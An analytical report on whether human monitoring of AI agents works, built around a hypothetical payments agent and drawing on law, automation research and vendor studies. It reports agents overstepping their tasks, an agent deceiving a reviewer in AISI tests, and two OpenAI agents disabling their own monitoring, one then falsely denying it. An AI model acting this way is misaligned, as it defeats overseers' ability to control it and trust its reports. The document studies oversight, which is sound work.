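Her point is about review, so it does little to undermine the senior managers regime, which she did not discuss. The regime requires managers to take reasonable steps and has never required them to approve each transaction. A firm can meet that standard with limits, tests and automatic checks. It is unclear what steps are reasonable when an agent may act in ways nobody predicted. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers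 need about AI.

The regulators had so far preferred to apply the same rules to every technology. In 2022 they asked firms whether to create a dedicated senior manager role for AI, and most respondents thought the existing regime was enough. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told the committee in April that the Bank was keeping this approach under review. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had also asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and markets.

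The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, published in August 2026, record a similar doubt among members from banks, technology companies and other organisations. They said a human in the loop may not be practical everywhere, and suggested simulating crises to see how systems respond to unexpected inputs. These are the members' own views and do not indicate future policy. The consortium planned to publish its final report later that year.

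### Self-driving cars and the end of monitoring

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has an unusually clear rule for when the person watching stops being responsible. To count as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally while its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs someone watching the road to be safe, such as the Uber car in Tempe, would not qualify, and its driver would stay responsible.

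Once the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving, a company called the authorised self-driving entity has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. That person still has duties such as insuring the car, and must take over when the car signals them to and gives them enough time. Vehicles that can travel without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator, which must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

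If the car drives badly, the regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A 2018 law separately covers compensation for injured people. The car's insurer normally pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Parliament thus moved responsibility to an organisation rather than one named person. The company must nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it gives the authorities, but that person is not responsible for how the car drives. The scheme is also untested, and in 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

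Under the same principle, the company would have two choices for the payments agent. It could give the clerk enough time and authority to stop a wrong payment, and then hold the clerk accountable for missing one. Otherwise, it would have to accept that the agent runs without effective monitoring, and whoever authorised it on those terms would be accountable for the result. At present the clerk watches but cannot intervene in time, and the Act does not accept such an arrangement as a basis for calling a car self-driving.

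### Company directors

Directors have a more general duty to oversee their company, whatever technology it uses. English law requires them to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. After a rogue trader brought down Barings Bank in 1995, the courts confirmed that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it. By the same reasoning, a board can leave payments to a manager who uses an AI agent, but it should expect reports on the agent's performance.

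In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they consciously ignore its reports. Claimants rarely succeed because they have to prove bad faith. The duty gives a board a reason to appoint an accountable owner for an important AI agent, but does not specify when to do so.

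### Which rules set a threshold

None of these laws requires an organisation to move from monitoring to accountable control when McDonough's signals appear, and those that set a threshold use other criteria.

| Rule | What brings it into play | What it then requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk use, from December 2027 at the earliest | A system that people can override and stop, and competent overseers with authority |
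| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a significant effect on an individual | A permitted ground for the decision and, usually, a right to human intervention |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision about an individual without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| UK senior managers regime | Being a regulated financial firm within the regime | Named managers who answer to the regulator |
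| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government authorisation of a vehicle as self-driving | A company that answers for how the vehicle drives |

Only the Automated Vehicles Act comes close to setting a threshold for escalation, because it ties the transfer of responsibility to whether safety depends on a person watching. The senior managers regime places the heaviest demands on individuals, but they apply from the firm's first day, before any agent has shown a problem. The AI Act and the data protection rules can require better monitoring or a real human decision, but an organisation can comply with either without appointing an accountable owner. Canada's directive also sets thresholds, by level of impact, but only for federal institutions.

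Under directors' duties and negligence law, the organisation makes the choice and courts judge it afterwards. Singapore's framework and Loop are voluntary, as is the draft international standard on human oversight. Nannini and colleagues criticise the draft for assuming that a system presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. All of these rules therefore leave the payments company free to keep its one clerk and name nobody.

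## Monitoring that exists only on paper

A company can have a written monitoring procedure, a full rota and a complete log, yet still be unlikely to notice a wrong payment. McDonough's fourth signal, nominal monitoring, describes this problem. It usually arises because the machine is nearly always right, so the people watching it find few errors and their attention and skill decline from lack of use. Laziness is seldom the main cause.

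### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, points out that engineers install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The paper calls this "an impossible task" when the system weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, because the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

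Drawing on experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but then somebody must notice when the alarm itself fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write numbers down without taking them in.

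People also miss more of the things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Wrong payments are also rare in the payments clerk's work, accounting for at most two of the 40 daily flags.

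Habituation adds to the problem, since people respond less and less to a signal that keeps turning out to be harmless. When the signal is a request for permission, people develop approval fatigue and stop reading what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

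Automation bias can affect people who are still paying attention. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or failed to act on problems the system had missed. Error rates were about 55% even when the pilots could check the information they needed.

The clerk can keep up on an ordinary day, because 40 flags at six minutes each take four hours and the day has time for 70. But six minutes is enough only if the evidence is short. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) mention a team of five AI agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading that record would take about half an hour, and a clerk who had to read as much for every flag could check only 14 a day.

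Skill declines more slowly. Bainbridge noted that people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and feared that early automated plants were relying on skills their operators had gained from manual work and later operators would never acquire. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that if a developer trains an agent on what tired users approve, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

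Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skill comes from older automation, studies of people using chatbots, and users' own accounts. This evidence makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how fast an overseer's skill declines. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise.

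Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practice on a simulator. The payments clerk has three spare hours a day and could spend some of them processing invoices without the agent.

### Wrong results that look right

People monitoring AI systems under pressure take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of them worked at the same company as the researchers. Some developers treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, which is sensible if the tests cover what matters.

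An overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a shortcut in checking has worked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

Passi and Singh saw a similar problem in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed the agent's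 steps.

They also described an error that can arise when data passes between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label then shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

The lead researcher looked for a few signs that would reveal a meaningless analysis, rather than trying to follow everything an agent did. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if their traces on a graph do not, something has already gone wrong. The payments clerk needs similar signs, such as a change in the supplier's account details since the last payment. That might expose a fraudster's bank account, while checking that the payment matches the invoice total will not.

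These laboratory staff had unusually good conditions for finding errors, because examining the agents' work was the purpose of their project. A clerk with 39 other flags to check has less reason to reconstruct each step. (Samir Passi is also an author of this study, the developer interviews and the position paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate teams would provide.)

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

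Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published figures on how well people review an agent's commands. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explained why the company was replacing these requests with an automated check for most users.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the request.

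The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check stopped 937 of them (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The automated check's performance did not change with the length of the session.

The check stopped 800 commands that testers approved. It missed 116, and testers stopped only six of those, so putting these reviewers behind the software would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116.

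In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The two kinds of request differ in how much they tell the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in current products show only a one-line command, while plans and previews of file changes give more information. Even a short command can be impossible to judge. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), approving a routine-looking command to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

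However, the gap between 3% and 39% does not measure how well people detect errors. A user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way, and most of the commands they approve are probably safe.

The experiment has limits. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, not on their own projects, and lost nothing by approving a bad command. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points rather than following the same people as they tired. Anthropic was also testing its own product to justify a commercial decision. It did not report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

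Anthropic found a similar pattern in data from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But an AI model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with its results if the reviewer sees few such changes and has time to study each one, but it would make little sense for a reviewer who has already handled fifty requests that day.

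### What an automated check cannot know

Automated checks do much worse when an action is ordinary in itself but outside what the user meant to allow. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checks in Claude Code and two other coding agents on development and operations tasks. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old files from certain experiments. The agent proposed deleting some files that belonged to another person, and the check approved the deletion.

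The three products' checks approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of allowed actions, with Claude Code's check at the upper end. The samples were small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, but they provide an error rate on legitimate work, which Anthropic's experiment lacks.

A stronger model did not reliably help, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating whose files the agent could change, and in which part of the system, the share of bad actions that the checks approved fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checks blocked fewer legitimate actions.

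The payments company would face the same problem if nobody told the software that the finance department had stopped paying a supplier.

People are sometimes more attentive than Anthropic's testers were. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. The session took about 11 minutes, the requests were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were ones to block. Those conditions made overreach easier to detect, but the tasks differ too much from Anthropic's to tell how much each condition contributed.

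In another group, an AI model handled the safe actions and referred all seven excessive ones to the participant. Participants still approved 46% of the excessive actions. Some may have done so deliberately because they wanted the lounge pass, but the result shows that a correct alert does not guarantee the recipient will stop the action.

### A reviewer who refused

Human review can still stop a persistent agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced AI models can do, sometimes with internet access and with some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 test runs in July went beyond their task and took actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project and tried to deceive the reviewer, who refused to approve the change. AISI found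 no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs.

The reviewer had advantages that the payments clerk lacks. The change needed the reviewer's approval to take effect, so this was review rather than monitoring. The reviewer also maintained the project and knew the rest of it well enough to judge a proposed change. One refusal does not show how often other reviewers would succeed.

AISI's own monitoring was less effective. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch these tests as they ran, so its staff noticed unusual activity only afterwards. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

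AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. It paused its highest-risk tests. In October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access and could resume most of its evaluations.

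### How to find out whether monitoring works

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that declaring that people oversee a system does not prove that they do. The most direct test is to plant known errors and count how many the monitors catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the monitor.

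The payments company could add one false invoice a day to those flagged for the clerk, and set its software to refuse the payment whatever the clerk decided. It would take time to learn much from the results, because a clerk who misses one error in seven still has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 planted in a month.

Planted errors also change what they measure. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A separate test invoice avoids some of this distrust if the company tells the clerk that tests exist and reveals each one afterwards. But if one flagged payment a day is really wrong, a daily test doubles the number of errors the clerk can find. Since people find common errors more easily than rare ones, the score will probably overstate how well the clerk would catch errors without the tests.

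Many organisations already have a simpler figure, the override rate, which is the share of an agent's actions that reviewers reject or change. IMDA recommends tracking it and warns that a low rate "may signal" rubber-stamping. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) goes further and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it.

That is a fair inference over many cases that include errors, but the rate alone proves nothing. Suppose the company holds flagged payments for an hour, and one of the 40 flags each day concerns a wrong payment. Four clerks with different habits would produce these average results over 40 working days:

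| What the clerk does | Override rate | Wrong payments stopped | Good payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the wrong payment | 2.5% | 40 | 0 |
| Rejects one payment a day at random | 2.5% | 1 | 39 |
| Rejects ten payments a day at random | 25% | 10 | 390 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The best clerk has the same override rate as one who picks at random, and most of the payments blocked by the clerk with the highest rate are good. If the agent flagged neither of the day's wrong payments, the clerk who approved everything would be right every time. The company therefore has to compare the override rate with an independent estimate of how many flagged payments are wrong, and review some of the decisions.

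Time per decision has a similar weakness. If the clerk's average falls from six minutes to one, the cause may be fatigue or practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people take longer over more complex cases. A clerk who gives a new supplier's £20,000 invoice the same 30 seconds as a monthly phone bill is probably not examining either.

The company can also record what share of alerts led someone to act, and how quickly. At Knight Capital, nobody acted on any of the 97 emails before the market opened. This measure needs a check on whether the action was right, because Yan's participants responded to every alert but often approved what they should have blocked.

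Evidence from errors discovered later takes longer to arrive but is harder to manipulate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated work and when anyone found defects in it. The payments company could count the incorrect payments that suppliers or auditors reported after the clerk had approved them.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance that managers may use to judge staff. They also cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. A clerk whose bonus depends on rejecting 2.5% of payments can do so without reading any of them. The figures are more useful for judging the flags, the workload and the time allowed, which the clerk does not control.

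### What an owner can add

If the clerk misses most of the planted errors, the company has to change something but need not escalate. It could write clearer flags, send the clerk fewer of them, or replace some checks with software. If the payments team can make these changes next week on its own authority, appointing an accountable owner would be a roundabout way to fix the flags.

An automated check stops 937 dangerous commands and people stop 143. If the check replaces the clerk, somebody still has to decide whether the 116 it misses are acceptable, how many safe commands it may block, and who will notice if it stops working. Software cannot be held accountable for those decisions, so better detection does not settle who is accountable.

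Naming an owner who changes nothing else would be just as incomplete. Suppose the head of payments becomes the agent's owner but relies on the same tired clerk, who catches 13.6% of flagged errors, the same rate as Anthropic's testers. With an hour's hold and one flagged error a day, the clerk would still save an average of £272 of the £4,000 that goes astray.

Unlike the clerk, an owner can decide what the agent may do and have those limits written into its instructions and checks. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. When they stated the limits and reran 384 tasks from the beginning, the agents proposed no actions outside them. But the researchers took the limits from the test's answer key, whereas a real owner will forget some and discover others only after a mistake. She can also pay for planted tests and suspend the agent if the catch rate falls below a level she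 set in advance.

Monitoring that exists only on paper is therefore a good reason to escalate to accountable control when it persists because nobody has both the authority and the duty to fix it. Passi and Singh likewise want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or require it to redo its work. At the payments company, the head of payments would also need the clerk's test results every month and the power to change the flags.

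## Autonomy and volume that outgrow the monitoring

A clerk who reliably catches errors among 40 flags a day may miss most of them among 400. McDonough's fifth signal appears when a system's volume or autonomy has outgrown the design of its monitoring, which puts the system outside its operating envelope. This can happen when the agent gets a stronger model, new tools or more work, runs for longer, or starts directing other agents, or when its users stop approving its steps. Each change can be sensible by itself, but often nobody makes a decision about their combined effect.

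### From 400 payments to 4,000

Suppose the payments company's business grows by 10% a month, while the agent still flags 10% of its payments and gets 0.5% wrong. After two years the agent makes about 4,000 payments a day, worth £8 million, and about 20 of them, worth £40,000, are wrong. Checking the 400 flagged payments takes 40 hours a day, but the company still has one clerk, who works seven.

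The clerk can check 70 flags a day, so the monitoring reached its limit at 700 payments a day, which the company passed after about six months. The agent worked as before, and no alarm went off. The company could have hired five more clerks, but it had cheaper options. The clerk could spend 63 seconds on each flag instead of six minutes, or let 330 unchecked flags pile up every day. Someone could also change the settings to make the agent flag only 1.75% of payments. The clerk would then have exactly a day's work again, and the company's reports would show every flag checked, but 20 payments a day would still go wrong.

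Holding flagged payments for an hour worked at the old volume, but it would not help much now either. Flags would arrive about once a minute, and each check takes six minutes. If the clerk took them in order, the hold on any payment flagged after the first quarter of an hour of the day would run out before the clerk had checked it. If the software then refused unchecked payments, the company would block hundreds of genuine invoices a day, and someone would soon ask to remove that rule.

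### Stronger models and longer runs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. At that rate of doubling, a company that approved its monitoring a year ago could now be running a model with ten times the horizon.

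The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

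Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A company therefore has to test each new model on its own invoices, and do so often given the pace of change, rather than rely on METR's chart for its agent's abilities.

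People are also letting agents work for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's typical stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest stretches (99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. Users' growing trust and ambition probably contributed.

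Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because METR had estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for one of Anthropic's models. That inference is weak because METR's figure describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs, and a model that fails half the time at that difficulty is hardly ready to work unmonitored.

Runs have since become longer. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article about Anthropic's customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with its automated permission check than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. He also runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. This stretches the monitoring even if no single agent changes,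 because one person now watches three or four of them. If an agent goes wrong at 11 p.m. and nobody looks until morning, just detecting the problem takes most of the night.

### More permissions and fewer approvals

One new tool can greatly expand what an agent can do. IMDA points out that an agent with access to a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them, without anyone connecting it to each system separately. If the payments company gave its agent a browser to download invoices, the agent might also be able to log in to a supplier's website and place an order.

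Evidence on how often organisations add tools is scarce, but Anthropic has published figures on permissions in Claude Code. Users can create allow-rules, which let the agent run a given kind of command without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had made such a rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules for running languages such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a program can do almost anything a command can. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 25% of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

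Many of these users probably wanted to stop one annoying request, but the rule stays in the settings and applies to later work they hadn't considered.

Approvals also decline with experience. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still watching but supervising differently.

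That is plausible, but the interruptions may have had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be enthusiasts, so the figures may partly reflect who kept using the product. Across Anthropic's public service for developers, people were also less involved in harder work. They had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

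A vendor can also change how much human approval a product requires, as Anthropic did in August when it made the automated check the default for most users. The check ignores allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, so the change removed some risky permissions as well as some human approvals. The change may well have made most users safer, given how few dangerous commands people stopped in Anthropic's experiment with professional testers. But a company that had approved the product on the understanding that its staff would confirm each action would have had to review that approval.

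### Agents that direct other agents

One request can start several agents at once. IMDA describes three simple arrangements: agents can work in sequence, each using the previous one's output; a supervising agent can call on specialists; or a group can work in parallel and pass tasks between its members. Specialisation has a safety benefit because a company can give each agent only the permissions its task needs.

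The benefit disappears if one agent can direct the others freely. Accountants have long prevented fraud by not letting the person who changes a supplier's bank details also pay the supplier. The payments company could keep this rule by giving the two tasks to separate agents. But if a supervising agent can instruct both, it can change the details and send the money, even though neither of the two agents has permission to do both.

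Little published evidence shows how often such arrangements fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that agents in real use increasingly start other agents. It lists multi-agent systems among the areas where safety practice is least mature and recommends that whoever operates the software that assigns the work should keep oversight coherent along the whole chain of agents. IMDA warns that some failures appear only over time and in realistic conditions, so separate tests of each agent cannot rule them out.

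### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

Monitoring can also shrink while the agent's work stays the same. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent, which was carrying out a repair, treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the company's security team. The other was moving a program and removed its monitoring so that the result would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

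In both cases the agent considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI thinks this may be a "benign" form of over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to finish its task, but it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. Two incidents are too few to show how common the behaviour is, but they show that an agent can leave its envelope while following what it takes to be orders. The false denial is also a reason not to rely on the agent's own account.

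OpenAI is trying to make monitoring harder for its models to disable. Bengio and colleagues recommend putting the controls for stopping an agent outside its reach, and the same approach suits alerts. The payments agent should have no permission to edit its own flagging rules. The company using the agent could also have a separate program send a test flag every morning, and block all payments if the flag doesn't reach the clerk.

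### How small changes add up

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) how an organisation can drift into danger without anyone intending it. He pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries, beyond which the organisation fails financially, staff have more work than they can accept, or accidents become likely. Managers press for efficiency, which moves work away from the financial boundary, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Both pressures push work towards the accident boundary.

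People feel the effects of inefficiency and overwork every day, but they may cross the accident boundary without noticing. When a system has several layers of defence, breaching one often has no visible effect because the others still hold. At the payments company, finance wants suppliers paid quickly and the clerk wants fewer flags. Both get what they want if the agent flags a smaller share of payments, and no one is there to argue for catching the payments that will go wrong. Rasmussen's remedy was to make the boundaries visible and help people recognise when they are close to them.

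Even people who see a warning may come to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The designers of the space shuttle's boosters had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, but the second flight, in November 1981, returned with a damaged seal. Engineers analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. Every safe return made later damage easier to accept, even when it was worse. In January 1986 a joint failed after a cold night and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and found that NASA's staff had largely followed their procedures.

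If nobody complains when a clerk leaves 10 flags unchecked on Monday, the clerk will find it easier to leave 30 on Friday. The company can make this harder by writing down its limits before it comes under pressure to exceed them.

Both accounts explain how drift happens, but they rely heavily on accidents that researchers examined afterwards, so they can't show how often drift ends badly. Organisations also relax rules because the rules were pointless, and this can look like drift from outside.

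### Rules that make a change count

Some regulators deal with drift by deciding in advance which changes need fresh approval. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a substantial modification must repeat its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

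This works best when somebody installs an update on a known date. But an agent's behaviour may also change without an update, as it adjusts to feedback or builds up a memory of past tasks. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace such drift. Their conclusion follows because a provider who can't tell how the agent has changed can't show that the original assessment's findings still apply. It does not cover the payments agent, which is not high-risk, but the company would have the same difficulty explaining itself to its auditors.

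The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices obtain approval for some changes before they make them. A manufacturer of software that finds strokes on brain scans might expect to retrain it for new scanners. It can submit a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. The methods for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results the new version must achieve.
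3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will manage them.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may need one. The approach suits AI agents well because it separates expected improvement from open-ended change. But the developer must know roughly what will change, which is easier for a stroke detector than for an agent whose users keep giving it new kinds of work.

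Singapore's voluntary framework covers more kinds of change. IMDA suggests organisations define triggers for review, such as a model update, a modified tool, a new business context or worse performance. Refining a prompt might need only a light review, while a new model or a change in autonomy might need a full one. A change affecting high-stakes decisions might require an immediate new risk assessment.

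None of these three approaches directly addresses the growth from 400 payments to 4,000. The EU and FDA rules concern changes to the product, and the payments agent is the same product at both volumes. IMDA's list could cover growth as a change in business context, but it does not mention volume. The company therefore has to write its own volume trigger.

### An envelope for the payments agent

An operating envelope needs limits that someone can check. The payments company might choose these:

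| Part of the envelope | What the company approved | What triggers reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Paying invoices from approved suppliers | Any other task, such as placing orders |
| Model | The version that the company tested | A new model, or new instructions that affect payments |
| Tools | Reading invoices and sending payments | Any new tool or permission |
| Value | Up to £1 million a day | Reaching the cap, or a request to raise it |
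| Volume | About 400 payments and 40 flags a day | More than 50 flags on any day |
| Running time | The clerk's seven-hour day | Any payment outside those hours |
| Other agents | None | Giving instructions to another agent, or taking them from one |
| Monitoring | One clerk, 10% of payments flagged, a working stop control | Any change to alerts or logs, or a week in which the agent flags less than 8% or more than 12% |

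Software can enforce the limits on value, tools and running time. At 10% growth a month, the £1 million cap would stop the agent in the third month, at about 500 payments. The clerk would not run out of time until about the sixth month, so the company would have roughly three months to decide what to do. Raising the cap would need approval, because a busy manager could otherwise raise it to avoid the inconvenience and lose the warning.

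To reassess, the company would use the new figures to recalculate whether the clerk can act within the intervention window and get through the day's flags. It would also test the agent on any new work. The agent should stay within the old limits until someone approves the change, because if it keeps running at the higher volume during the review, the trigger only records the breach.

If the limits were so tight that every small prompt change led to a full review, staff would soon find ways around the process, which is the kind of adaptation Rasmussen described. IMDA's lighter reviews for minor changes are a sensible response.

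Exceeding the limits of the monitoring does not by itself justify escalating to accountable control. The company could hire five clerks, test their work and continue monitoring. The case for escalation becomes strong when the agent's role keeps expanding and nobody has the authority to refuse it more work.

### Autonomy that an agent has earned

If the limits on an agent's autonomy could only stay the same or tighten, a reliable agent would be underused. Bengio and colleagues argue that approval requirements can relax as agents demonstrate reliability, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They want developers to use performance data to decide when to relax the requirements, instead of fixing the level of autonomy once.

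The argument is sound, and it is compatible with treating growth as a warning. For example, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, widened its coding agents' powers in stages and prepared the controls for each stage first. In IMDA's account, it initially gave the agents only to its own staff, in October 2025, for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that period it set up central logging and tested its controls against attack. It is now gradually extending the agents to other agencies, with approved connections, and plans to include contractors later. It has also reduced the number of approvals by letting agents run some commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can affect. IMDA gives no figures on errors, so the case illustrates a method without proving that it prevents harm.

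How much evidence is enough depends on what could go wrong. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. Suppose the payments company wants to stop checking for payments to fraudsters once it is confident that they occur less than once in 10,000 payments. It needs 30,000 payments with no such case, which takes 75 working days at 400 a day. If the vendor replaces the model every three months (about 63 working days), each replacement restarts the count before it reaches 30,000. A count with no fraud is also weak evidence if the company would not have noticed a payment to a fraudster.

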